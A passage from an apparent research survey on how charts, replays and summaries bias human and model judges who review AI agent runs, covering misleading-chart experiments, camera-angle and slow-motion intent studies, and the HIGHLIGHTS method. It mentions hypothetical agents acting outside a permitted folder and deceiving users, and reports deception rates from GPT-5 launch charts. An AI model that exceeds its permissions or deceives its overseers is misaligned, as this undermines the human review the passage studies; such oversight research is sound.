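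Models can become more accurate without reading charts as people do. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on grouping and recognizing shapes and colors. On silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than the human participants, but only four of those matched people in which images they got wrong as closely as people match each other. Poonam, Vázquez and Ropinski (2026), in *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers*, trained smaller image models on the 1984 tasks and also found limited agreement with people. A developer who tests a dashboard on a model therefore can't assume that human reviewers will misread the same charts the model does.

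Models also differ in what they do when they can't see a difference. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tests them on pairs of nearly identical charts, shown in both orders. Gemini-3-Pro was right 95% of the time and GPT-5.2 80%. Most open models scored below 50%, and one of them, DeepSeek-VL, chose whichever chart came first in 99.9% of cases. If a judge like that compared charts of two agents' runs, it would in effect decide by the order of the images.

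### Whether the rankings predict anything

Reda and colleagues argue that researchers should stop running experiments to rank visual encodings. A ranking describes how the designer turned data into marks, they say, but viewers see a whole image, whose appearance also depends on the data and on small design details. Two scatterplots with the same encoding can look quite different if one has filled dots and the other has outlined ones. In icon arrays, which show a proportion as a grid of small symbols, the arrangement of the symbols accounts for most of the variation in people's accuracy. Each combination of encoding, task, data and detail would need its own experiment, and there are far too many to test.

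In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues showed people two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second and had them redraw what they had seen. The 1984 ranking of visual encodings did not hold even with two values. The number of values affected performance about ten times as much as the choice of encoding. This suggests that in a chart of an agent's run, the number of steps shown may matter more than the choice between bars and circles.

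Reda and colleagues propose replacing the experiments with computer models of early human vision. As a demonstration, they reduced images of scatterplots to about 1,000 statistics and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two plots had the stronger correlation. At all six strengths of correlation, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was close to the smallest that people could, although it was trained without any human answers. They acknowledge that the method covers only scatterplots so far and leaves out attention, memory and reasoning. A judge relies on all three when deciding whether a breach was deliberate.

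Lee and colleagues make the best case for continuing the experiments, although they were not writing in reply to critics. They agree that no single ranking works for every task, but argue that experiments on isolated marks and on whole charts together show when a result will carry over. People judge the tilt of a lone line about as accurately as a position, yet they read pie charts badly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to competing cues, since the slices also vary in area. When they varied area in their own experiment, the accuracy of tilt judgments fell almost to chance. An ordinary perception experiment therefore found the kind of interaction that Reda and colleagues say rankings miss.

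The critique also relies on the kind of experiment it questions. Its best evidence, the rainbow studies, comes from changing the encoding and measuring accuracy, and researchers needed human results to show that the vision model worked. Reda and colleagues seem right that a designer can't tell from an encoding's rank which drawing of a run will produce better verdicts. But replications have supported the 1984 results on how accurately people compare two bars, and designers can use them for that narrower question.

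### When a misreading changes the verdict

All these studies measure errors in reading values. Such an error changes a verdict only if it moves the reading across the judge's threshold for rejecting a run. Suppose a judge rejects any run in which the calls outside the folder exceed 10% of the calls inside it. For the 40-call run, the true figure is 2/38, or 5.3%. Suppose also that readings are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for a bar chart and 4 for a pie chart, roughly in line with the 1984 errors. The table gives the chance that a misreading produces the wrong verdict.

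| True figure | Bar chart | Pie chart |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1% | 12% |
| 9% | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Doubling the reading error matters a great deal at 5.3% and not at all at 30%. At 9%, the verdict is unreliable with either chart. These random errors also flip verdicts in both directions, since a run at 11% can look like 9%. Much of their effect therefore cancels out in the net shift.

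A consistent distortion, by contrast, shifts verdicts in one direction. With an exponent of 0.7, the bubble chart makes 5.3% look like 13%, and a judge who reads it that way rejects the run. Any run with a true figure between 3.7% and 10% would also be rejected, and no run would change from rejected to accepted. The size of the net shift toward rejection would depend on how many runs fall in that range.

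Recent models also have trouble judging values near a cutoff. In one example from *Chartographer* (2026), models had to count the bars in a chart that exceed 0.25. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o all correctly answered two for the original chart. In an altered version, several bars were close to 0.25 and the right answer was three, but the models answered four, five and one, respectively.

Many rules for agents have no such cutoff. In the 40-call run, a single edit outside the folder is enough for rejection, so the judge only needs to notice the small bar and know what it stands for. Whether the judge thinks it is a nineteenth or an eighth of the large bar makes no difference. For rules like this, the experiments on detecting an odd mark are more relevant than the ones on estimating percentages, and they favor a change of hue over a short bar.

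## Experiments with misleading charts

A misleading chart leads readers to a wrong conclusion even though its data are accurate. The experiments below measure errors caused by a chart's design, whereas those on reading position, length and area mostly measured the errors readers make with properly drawn charts. Researchers typically draw the same data twice, once properly and once with a known distortion, and compare readers' answers. The charts show data such as home sales and tax rates rather than agent behavior, but developers report agents' success rates in the same kinds of chart, so the same distortions could change a reader's opinion of an agent.

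### Five common distortions

A truncated axis starts above zero. In a bar chart, this means the bар heights aren't proportional to the values, so small differences look large.

An inverted axis has its low values at the top, so a line slopes down as the quantity rises. In a well-known chart of gun deaths in Florida, an inverted axis makes a rise in deaths look like a fall at first glance.

Stretching a chart changes how steep its lines look. A line that rises 1 centimeter across a chart 4 centimeters wide has an angle of 14 degrees. If the designer makes the chart twice as tall and half as wide, the same line rises at 45 degrees. Designers often follow the advice to aim for slopes near 45 degrees, but Kosara (2016) points out that this advice came from a model run on limited data, and that people compare slopes most precisely at much shallower angles. So it is hard to say which shape is undistorted.

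Dual axes put two quantities on separate scales in the same chart, so a higher line doesn't necessarily represent a larger quantity. One real chart plots abortions and cancer screenings this way, and a reader who ignores the scales can conclude that there were more abortions than screenings.

A selective time window shows only the part of the record that suits the designer. If an agent's weekly success rate is 94, 90, 84, 86, 88 and 90 percent over six weeks, a chart that begins in week 3 shows steady improvement, although the agent ends below where it started. A careful reader can recover the true values from a truncated or inverted axis by reading the labels, but can't recover the weeks that a selective window leaves out.

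### The lie factor

Edward Tufte, who writes about chart design, proposed a measure of exaggeration called the lie factor:

lie factor = (relative change shown in the graphic) / (relative change in the data)

Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and another in 94%, and a developer draws the two rates as bars on an axis that starts at 88%. The bars are 2 and 6 units high. The second bar is 200% taller than the first, but the second rate is only 4.4% higher, so the lie factor is 200 / 4.4, or about 45.

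If a bar chart's axis starts at *b* and its first and second values are *x* and *y*, the change in the graphic is (*y* − *x*)/(*x* − *b*) and the change in the data is (*y* − *x*)/*x*. Dividing the change in the graphic by the change in the data gives *x*/(*x* − *b*), so the ratio can be calculated without *y*.

| Axis starts at | Bar heights | Difference shown | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 and 94 | 4.4% | 1 |
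| 50 | 40 and 44 | 10% | 2.25 |
| 80 | 10 and 14 | 40% | 9 |
| 88 | 2 and 6 | 200% | 45 |

*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2020) reproduces a Fox News chart that showed a US tax rate rising from 35% to 39.6% on an axis starting at 34%. The chart's lie factor is 35/(35 − 34), or 35.

A lie factor below 1 means the chart understates the difference. On the logarithmic axis from the 40-call example, the bar for calls inside the folder is about 5.25 times as tall as the bar for calls outside it, but the true ratio is 19 to 1. The lie factor is therefore (5.25 − 1)/(19 − 1), or about 0.24.

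The lie factor depends on the order of the bars. If the developer puts the 94% agent first, the bars shrink from 6 units to 2, and the lie factor is 94/6, or about 16, even though the chart contains the same two bars. The measure also describes only the drawing, so researchers have to question people to find out how much the drawing changes what they think.

### Human experiments

Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015), in *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, ran an early online study of four distortions: a truncated axis, an inverted axis, a stretched aspect ratio, and a misleading use of area to show quantity. According to Correll and colleagues, people rated differences as larger when a bar chart's axis did not start at zero. A course commentary on the study reports that the stretched line chart had the largest effect, and suggests that readers find it harder to imagine a chart with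 a different shape than one with a different baseline.

The 2015 study compared single pairs of good and bad charts, so an effect might have depended on the particular chart. Correll and colleagues therefore showed each participant many charts. They varied the slope of the data, the starting point of the axis, whether the chart used bars or lines, and whether the question was about single values or the trend. Participants rated on a five-point scale how severe or important the difference was. Starting the axis above zero made differences seem larger across designs, even when a visible break in the axis or bars that faded out toward the bottom made the truncation obvious.

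Lauer and O'Brien (2020) made four pairs of charts. One pair showed home sales rising from 15,509 to 16,303, about 5%. In the misleading version, the axis started at 15,000, which gives a lie factor of about 30. Participants rated the increase from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"), and their ratings tended to differ between versions. Lauer and O'Brien had earlier tested misleading charts with explanatory text, and people's answers still differed between versions.

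*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments on whether warnings reduce the effect of truncated axes. Across the experiments, 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after the researchers explained truncation, and people who scored well on a test of graph reading were no less susceptible. Doctoral students were susceptible too, although those in quantitative fields were slightly less so when given no warning. A developer's note saying "axis starts at 88" is therefore unlikely to cancel the effect of the bars.

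These studies asked for impressions, which have no correct answer. Tests with correct answers can measure how much misleading charts reduce accuracy. CHARTOM asks the same questions about a good and a bad chart of the same data, and people's accuracy fell from 89% on the good charts to 49% on the bad ones. On CALVI, another test designed for people, accuracy was 80% on ordinary charts and 39% on misleading ones. But CALVI asks different questions about the two kinds of chart, so some of that gap may be because the questions about misleading charts were harder.

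### Whether a truncated axis deceives

Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics* popularized the view that charts of positive values should start at zero, because starting higher makes a small change look big. Many later writers apply the rule only to bar charts. Alberto Cairo, for example, advises a zero baseline when a chart shows values by height or length, but not when it shows them by position and angle, as a line chart does.

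Defenders of truncation also have good examples. The magazine *National Review* tweeted a chart of average global temperature on an axis from −10 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit, which made a century of warming look like a flat line. That axis includes zero, but zero degrees Fahrenheit is an arbitrary point, and a change of one or two degrees matters a lot. Charts of share prices and carbon dioxide levels also often need a narrow range to show changes that matter.

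The ratings show that truncation changes people's impressions, but calling the higher rating an error assumes that the chart starting at zero gives the right impression. Correll and colleagues found that the effect extends beyond ordinary bar charts, which weakens the case for exempting line charts from starting at zero. Jessica Witt, whose study they discuss, avoided that assumption by asking people to classify the size of an effect. They made the fewest errors when the axis covered 1.5 standard deviations of the data. For runs that pass about 92% of the time, one standard deviation is 27 percentage points, so the axis would cover about 40 points. If her result carries over to pass/fail data, an axis from 60 to 100 would suit the two agents, with a lie factor of 3 instead of 45.

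Even when the axis starts at zero, the difference between the two agents can look large or small depending on which rate is plotted. They fail in 10% and 6% of their runs. Bars of the failure rates show a 40% drop, while bars of the success rates show a 4.4% rise, and both charts have a lie factor of 1. Someone who has to clean up after each failure will care about the 40%.

The number of runs matters too. If each rate comes from 100 runs, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. A chart that makes that gap look enormous is misleading. With 10,000 runs each, the standard error is about 0.4 points and the gap is almost certainly real. Correll and colleagues advise designers to consider how large a difference would be meaningful, whatever type of chart they use. This seems better than a fixed rule, though the designer must then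 decide before drawing the chart what size of difference would matter.

### Experiments on models

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, ran the largest paired test of models. They drew each of 800 data tables twice in the same style, once properly and once with one of eight distortions. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered a question about each chart on a seven-point scale. The prompts did not hint that any chart was distorted. The table gives the number of models whose answers shifted significantly between the two versions.

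| Distortion | Models affected, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 10 |
| Stretched aspect ratio | 9 |
| Line chart of unordered categories | 8 |
| Truncated axis | 7 |
| Bubbles with radius, not area, matching the value | 6 |
| Dual axes | 5 |
| Three-dimensional pie chart | 3 |
| Bar chart of continuous data | 3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the least affected, with three significant shifts. It detected the inversion in 79 of the 100 charts with inverted axes, while the open models detected it in none. The counts of significant shifts may be too low, because the statistical test detects consistent shifts in one direction and, like a net shift, can miss changes that cancel out.

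In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on questions with correct answers. The models answered 26.4% of the questions about misleading charts correctly, compared with the 25.6% expected from guessing. They were about 24 percentage points more accurate on ordinary charts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the misleading charts, with 39.9%.

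Some of the success on real charts came from memory. The researchers identified 22 questions about real events that a well-informed model might answer without the chart. GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. A model judging an agent's run cannot recall the run from memory, so the scores on charts of invented data are probably a better guide to how well it would judge.

*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misleading ChartQA, a set of 3,026 questions about 21 kinds of chart distortion. Each question has one wrong answer that matches what the distortion suggests, so the researchers can separate readers who were misled by it from readers who made some other mistake. In an early version with 16 models, the best scored 48%. Models chose the suggested answer most often when an axis ran in an unusual direction, in 67% of cases. They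 chose it in 52% of cases when the chart showed only selected data.

Later models do better. On 305 of these questions, *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 55% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose the suggested answer 19% of the time. Tonglet and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly on the charts where the older models had done no better than guessing, and 89.5% on ordinary charts. That gap of about 34 points was no smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The gap may persist in the successors to all these models, even if they read charts better in general.

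### People and models on the same charts

Chen and colleagues compare their best model's score of 48% with the general public's average of 39%, but the public took CALVI, a much smaller test with different questions. Comparisons on CALVI and CHARTOM are fairer because the 19 older models answered the same questions as people.

| Test | People, ordinary | People, misleading | Models, ordinary | Models, misleading |
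|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% | 52% | 24% |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% | 48% | 22% |

People were more accurate than the models throughout. Their accuracy also fell by more points on the misleading charts, but the models started much closer to chance, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

On Lauer and O'Brien's four pairs, the average change in rating was similar for people and models. The models' ratings changed significantly for the bar and line charts with truncated axes, but not for the bubble chart or the three-dimensional pie chart. Four pairs are too few to establish that models and people react alike, and other results suggest that they do not. When a chart encoded values as areas, people answered 91.5% of the questions correctly and the models 7.4%. When a chart had dual axes, people answered 16.1% correctly and the models 35.5%. Only five charts used areas and eight used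 dual axes, and people may not have been tested on all the charts the models were given. If the differences hold up, they are another sign that people and models misread different charts.

### Remedies

Tonglet and colleagues compared six ways to protect a model from misleading charts without retraining it. Four kept the original chart and added a warning that named the distortion, the axis labels as text, the data as a table, or both the labels and the table. The other two replaced the chart, either with a table given to a text-only model or with a new chart drawn from the table using standard software. For every method except the warning, a model first had to extract the labels or data from the misleading chart. The table shows the percentage of questions about misleading charts that three open models answered correctly.

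| Remedy | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| Warning added | 23.1 | 29.4 | 24.5 |
| Axis labels added | 21.7 | 28.0 | 23.8 |
| Data table added | 28.0 | 21.0 | 25.9 |
| Labels and table added | 28.0 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Table instead of chart | 42.0 | 39.9 | 44.1 |
| Redrawn chart | 32.2 | 39.2 | 25.9 |

Replacing the misleading chart with a table improved the models' results by 15 to 20 percentage points. Redrawing the chart improved them by 10 and 15 points for two of the models but only 2 for the third. Nothing added alongside the misleading chart made a significant difference, including a warning, which was not enough for people either. Adding the table had almost no effect because the models tended to rely on the chart.

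The table lowered accuracy on ordinary charts by 5 to 9 points because the extraction introduced errors. Extraction also fails most often on the charts where it would be most useful. InternVL2.5-8B recovered the data correctly from 81% of charts with truncated axes, but from only 15% of those with inverted axes and none of those with dual axes. A table also can't help with a selective time window, because it omits the same weeks as the chart.

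The two best remedies may do little for stronger models. GPT-5 mini lost 9 points on misleading charts and 20 on ordinary ones when a table replaced the chart. However, a much smaller text model answered the questions about the table, so the loss may come from switching to a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues tried both remedies on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B with the questions from Misleading ChartQA. Using a table raised its score by 3.6 points, and redrawing the chart lowered it by 1.3.

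Their own system, ChartCynics, crops and enlarges the title, legend and axes, and a model inspects these for distortions before it has seen the question. A separate program extracts the text and numbers. The model that answers then gets both reports, with instructions to explain why the tempting answer is wrong. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 70% to 81% and halved how often the distortion misled it. A diagnosis such as "the axis starts at 15,000, so read the numbers" may be more useful than a general warning, but the system changes too many things at once to be sure.

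Unlike these researchers, someone preparing an agent's run for a judge can take the data from the log rather than extract them from a chart. The results for the older models suggest giving the judge those numbers instead of a chart that might mislead, because a judge that gets both may rely on the chart.

### Detecting distortions in real charts

For *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) assembled Misviz, a set of 2,604 real charts, and had people label them with 12 kinds of distortion. The most common, found in 32% of the charts, was "misrepresentation", in which the sizes of the bars or slices do not match the printed numbers.

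GPT-4.1 correctly classified 84% of the charts as misleading or not. Flagging every chart would have scored 69%, the share that were misleading. GPT-4.1 caught 94% of the misleading charts but, judging by its scores, also flagged about four in ten of the sound ones. Naming the distortions was harder. OpenAI's o3 did best, identifying exactly the right set for 59% of the misleading charts.

The researchers also built a checker that applies fixed rules to the positions and labels of an axis. On synthetic charts with known axis data, 99.7% of the charts it flagged were misleading, but it found only about half of the misleading ones because its rules cover six of the 12 distortions. On real charts, it had to extract the axis data from the image first, and its accuracy fell sharply. A team that generates its own charts of agents' runs already has the axis data, so such a checker could catch a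 truncated or inverted axis before any judge sees the chart. It would not catch bars that don't match their labels, because it doesn't measure the bars. GPT-4.1 had trouble with this too, and misjudging the sizes of bars, slices or other shapes caused 10 of the 30 errors on real charts that the researchers examined.

### The charts at the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI showed charts with this fault during its GPT-5 launch livestream on August 7, 2025. One chart compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The labeled scores were 74.9% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 52.8% for GPT-5 without it, 69.1% for the older model o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o. But the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, and the part of GPT-5's bar labeled 52.8% was taller than either. The o3 score was 124% higher than GPT-4o's, so drawing their bars at equal height gave a lie factor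 of zero. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the livestream version a "mega chart screwup", and the company's written announcement had the same scores with correct bars.

Another chart compared how often the models behaved deceptively. Under "coding deception", GPT-5 was labeled 50.0% and o3 47.4%, yet GPT-5 had the shorter bar. The written announcement listed GPT-5's rate as 16.5%, about 65% lower than o3's, so the label on GPT-5's bar was wrong, but the bars were in the right order.

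A viewer of the livestream could not have known whether to believe the heights of the bars or the numbers printed on them. ChartCynics instructs its model to treat the printed numbers as the truth. This rule recovers the correct scores on the SWE-bench chart, but on the deception chart it leads to the conclusion that GPT-5 deceived people slightly more often than o3. GPT-5 actually did so about a third as often. Extracting the printed numbers into a table or redrawing the chart from them would have repeated the error, which could only have been corrected using the original results.

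## Experiments in which people judge recorded behavior

Judging behavior, unlike reading a chart, depends partly on what people believe about the actor, such as whether an act was deliberate. Psychologists have studied how recordings affect such judgments since the 1980s, mainly because courts and referees rely on video. In the best-controlled experiments, several cameras film the same event at once, so the recordings differ only in how they show it. The actors are almost always people, but a few studies use drawn figures or software agents.

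### Camera angle in recorded confessions

Police in the United States usually film an interrogation from behind the interrogator, with the camera on the suspect. *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Beers and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1986 experiment that tested whether the camera angle matters. Three cameras filmed a staged interrogation in which a detective accused a woman of stealing clothing and she eventually confessed. One camera showed mainly the suspect, one mainly the detective, and one both equally.

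Students each watched one of the three videos. Those who saw mainly the suspect rated the interrogation least coercive, and those who saw mainly the detective rated it most coercive. Those who saw both equally gave ratings in between. Viewers were about equally confident whichever video they saw, even if it gave them a poor view of the suspect.

The researchers attribute this to a salience effect, in which people tend to overestimate how much the most visible person caused what happened. If viewers mainly see the suspect, the confession looks like the suspect's own choice.

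A 1992 follow-up found the same bias with staged confessions to rape, drug trafficking and burglary. People who saw the suspect and the interrogator equally judged the confessions about as voluntary as people who only heard a recording or read a transcript did. People who saw mainly the suspect judged them more voluntary. If audio and transcripts are a fair baseline, the bias comes from the usual police practice of filming mainly the suspect.

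The effect on verdicts was less clear. In the 1992 study, the format had no apparent effect on average judgments of guilt, although people who thought a confession was more voluntary also tended to think guilt was more likely. *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) reports that the camera angle also influences judgments of guilt.

Lassiter and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. In one experiment, 362 students deliberated in groups of about five, as jurors do. In others, the researchers warned viewers about the bias, directed their attention to what the suspect said, or used a longer confession from a case. The bias persisted each time. In their account of the early studies, they report the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is hard to say how many verdicts a different camera angle would change.

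### Body cameras and dashboard cameras

A body camera faces outward, so its footage mostly leaves out the officer wearing it, while a dashboard camera shows the officer from a distance. The salience effect predicts that the officer's actions will look less deliberate in body camera footage. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) tested this prediction in eight experiments.

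In one experiment, 250 people watched either body camera or dashboard camera footage of real police incidents and rated the officers' intent. The average rating was 5.10 for body cameras and 5.61 for dashboard cameras, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. The gap was larger for recommended punishment, at 0.76 standard deviations. The researchers also staged scenes in which one person bumped into another, and filmed them with both cameras at once. Intent ratings were again lower for the body camera.

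Another experiment tested the explanation by showing people footage of someone tipping over a cup or kicking over a trash can and asking them to rate intent on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 6.40 for footage shot from the outside and 4.97 for body camera footage that showed nothing of the wearer. When the wearer's arms or feet were visible, the body camera average rose to 6.46. Adding the wearer's name and photograph barely raised the average, so the ratings seem to depend on seeing the body move.

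In the last experiment, 203 people in Chicago who were eligible for jury duty read a police report about an officer who knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who then accelerated and crashed. Some also watched footage of the incident from one of the two cameras. The table shows how many would have indicted the officer on each charge.

| Charge | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
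|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 73% | 49% | 71% |
| Battery | 76% | 53% | 69% |
| Aggravated battery | 76% | 49% | 60% |
| Official misconduct | 79% | 65% | 79% |

The differences were statistically significant for every charge except official misconduct. The gap between the two cameras ranged from 12 to 22 percentage points.

The intent ratings only weakly predicted indictment. People who read only the report rated the officer's intent lowest, at 2.10, compared with 3.09 for those who watched the body camera video and 3.63 for those who watched the dashboard camera video. Yet they were the most willing to indict on three of the four charges. Turner and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that people who read the report imagined something different from what the video showed.

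### Slow motion and perceived intent

Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, showed people a video of a robbery that ended in a shooting. Viewers who saw it in slow motion were more likely to think the shooter had acted deliberately. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), the researchers then simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people. At normal speed, 39 juries would have begun deliberating with a unanimous vote to convict, compared with 150 in slow motion.

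The fourfold increase depends on all 12 jurors having to agree. If jurors vote independently, the figures correspond to about 76% of individuals voting to convict at normal speed and 85% in slow motion, since 0.763¹² ≈ 0.039 and 0.854¹² ≈ 0.150. A single judge would be about 9 percentage points more likely to convict after watching in slow motion.

The researchers think slow motion makes viewers feel that the actor had more time to decide. Telling viewers how much time had actually passed reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people in total, showing the video at both speeds also reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Press reports give different figures for the bias that remained. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?*, juries that saw both versions were still about 55% more likely to be unanimous for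 first-degree murder than juries that saw only normal speed. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that viewers of both versions were just under twice as likely to vote for that verdict.

Later studies found weaker and more mixed effects. Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023), in *Slow motion bias*, showed 102 people four basketball fouls at normal, half and quarter speed. Ratings of intent were 0.28 standard deviations higher at quarter speed than at normal speed, but half speed made no clear difference. Participants who saw a label giving the playback speed gave lower ratings overall, but slowing the video raised their ratings just as much, so the label, like the warnings about camera angle, did not remove the bias.

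*Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias* (2024) tested five playback speeds, with 60 people per speed. When the accompanying information described the act as a killing, judgments of criminal intent differed most between the very fast and very slow versions.

Experts may react differently to slow motion. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (2018) found that referees gave harsher penalties after watching slow-motion clips. But Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, found no overall bias among 80 elite English football officials judging 60 incidents. On average, 53.8% of officials called the contact deliberate when they watched it in slow motion and 56.3% when they watched it at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

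The average difference was small because slow motion changed judgments in opposite directions. In slow motion, officials judged incidents that had earned a yellow card on the field as less deliberate and less severe, and those that had earned a red card as more deliberate and more severe. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that playback speed did not matter.

The experiment also varied how much play each clip showed. Every clip lasted six seconds, so a clip at quarter speed covered only 1.5 seconds of play, centered on the contact. Mather and Breivik suggest that this closer view of the contact helped officials tell moderate fouls from severe ones. A panel of senior referees later judged the same incidents, and the officials agreed with the panel about equally often at both speeds (55.4% in slow motion and 55.0% at normal speed). There is no independent measure of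 what a player intended, so higher ratings in slow motion are not necessarily less accurate.

### Actors drawn as plain shapes

An agent's log contains no human body, so a designer who wants to show an actor has to draw one. People readily see intentions in very simple drawings. Heider and Simmel (1944) showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a door. Almost everyone described the shapes as living characters that chased, fought or hid from one another.

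*The Wolfpack Effect* (Gao, McCarthy and Scholl, 2010) showed that the way shapes point can make them appear to chase something. Arrowhead-like shapes moved at random around a screen with a disc on it. When the shapes kept turning to point at the disc, they seemed to hunt it as a pack, although their paths were unrelated to it. This false impression made people worse at detecting a real chase, and when they steered the disc themselves, they avoided the shapes that pointed at it.

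The study by Gao and colleagues is probably the closest human evidence on drawing behavior that has no natural appearance, because orientation was purely the designer's choice. A diagram of the 40-call run might show the agent as an arrowhead that moves between folders. If the arrowhead pointed at the neighboring folder from call 12 to call 27, a viewer might think the agent had been planning to return, even though the log records only two separate calls. However, the study measured detection and avoidance, not verdicts on whether an act was acceptable.

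In *The impact of video speed on intention attribution*, Schütz, Betsch and Plessner (2026) asked people how intentional the actions of animated stick figures were. The figures committed fouls in soccer and hockey or attacked someone with an axe or a gun, in scenes lasting between half a second and two seconds. In three experiments with 98, 81 and 104 people, viewers generally saw more intent in the slower animations, and a fourth experiment with real sports videos found the same pattern. The reactions of drawn bystanders changed the effect of speed, but approving or disapproving crowd noise did not. So the slow-motion bias does not require realistic footage, and the other figures in a drawing can affect how people judge the main one.

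### From human actors to agents

Unlike a video of a person, a replay of a log has no natural speed. Suppose that call 27 of the 40-call run, which edits the settings file, took half a second, and each test run took two minutes. A replay at one second per call would show the edit at half speed and the tests at 120 times their real speed. If the slow-motion effect carries over, the edit would look more deliberate than at true speed. But the effect seems to depend on viewers feeling that the actor had time to think, and they may not feel that about software, which can do a lot in half a second.

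The salience effect may carry over more easily. A dashboard that lists the agent's calls but hides the instructions and error messages it received is a bit like a camera that shows only the suspect. Call 27 looks like the agent's own initiative, but if the dashboard also shows an error message that names the settings file, the call looks more like a response to the error. The comparison is imperfect because everyone in the confession experiments heard the same words, whereas hiding the error message removes information that a judge needs.

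Some interfaces give agents bodies. Zhao and colleagues, for example, draw each running agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Turner's results with visible arms and feet suggest that drawing agents this way could make their actions seem more intentional than a plain list would, but Zhao and colleagues did not ask about intent in their study of the interface.

Even if such effects exist, they matter only for some verdicts. A judge doesn't need an opinion about intent to decide whether the tests passed or whether any call reached outside the folder. Intent matters more when the question is whether an agent deliberately deceived its user or just made a mistake. The Chicago experiment also shows that a rendering can raise ratings of intent while lowering the number of people who want to indict. The human studies therefore make rendering bias plausible for agents, but we can't use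 them to predict its size or, in some cases, its direction.

### Judging an agent from selected moments

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, choose what people see for a different reason. An agent may play thousands of games, more than anyone has time to watch. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the usual summary as a fixed number of clips, each showing the same number of consecutive steps.

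The best-known method for choosing the clips is HIGHLIGHTS, by Amir and Amir (2018). It picks moments when the choice of action matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula for the importance of a state *s*:

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and the maximum and minimum are over all available actions. If a game character stands next to an enemy, and its best move is worth 100 points and its worst −20, the importance is 120. In an empty corridor, where the best move is worth 100 and the worst 95, the importance is 5.

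As the agent plays, the program keeps a fixed number of clips. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, the program replaces the old state with the new one and includes some neighboring steps for context. This can fill a summary with nearly identical important moments. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important.

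Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS method on agents playing Pac-Man. People judged the agents' abilities more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS summaries than from clips chosen by simpler rules. *I Don't Think So* (2021) also credits the method with helping people understand what agents can do, but finds it weaker for comparing agents. Two agents may treat the same situations as important and act alike in them, even if one is much worse overall. Their summaries then look similar and obscure the difference between the agents. The paper instead proposes showing situations in which the agents would act differently. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) develops a similar approach for robots and searches for scenarios that make the contrast clear.

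Researchers also have to decide what to hide within each clip. The user study in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used clips of about five seconds, with the bottom of the screen cropped out. That area showed the points, lives and remaining moves, which could have biased viewers who were supposed to judge the agent by its behavior. A judge who needs to know whether the agent succeeded would probably want to see the score.

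HIGHLIGHTS can miss violations because it relies on the agent's own estimates of reward. If an agent's training rewards only passing tests, its estimates don't account for breaking permissions. A step outside the permitted folder could have low importance and never appear in the summary. Most agents built on language models don't produce such estimates, so an evaluator would need another measure of importance.

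### Displays of agent runs

Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing whether the display changes human verdicts on AI agents. Both showed each agent run to some people in an ordinary display and to others in a new one.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) had 14 people check a web agent's answers to eight tasks, such as finding the cheapest apartment in Detroit. Half of the answers were wrong. The ordinary display showed the answer, links to the pages the agent visited and a list of its steps. HANSEL adds live copies of the pages that supported the answer, with the agent's filters and searches still in place and the relevant parts in red. Participants had five minutes per task to accept the answer or submit a better one.

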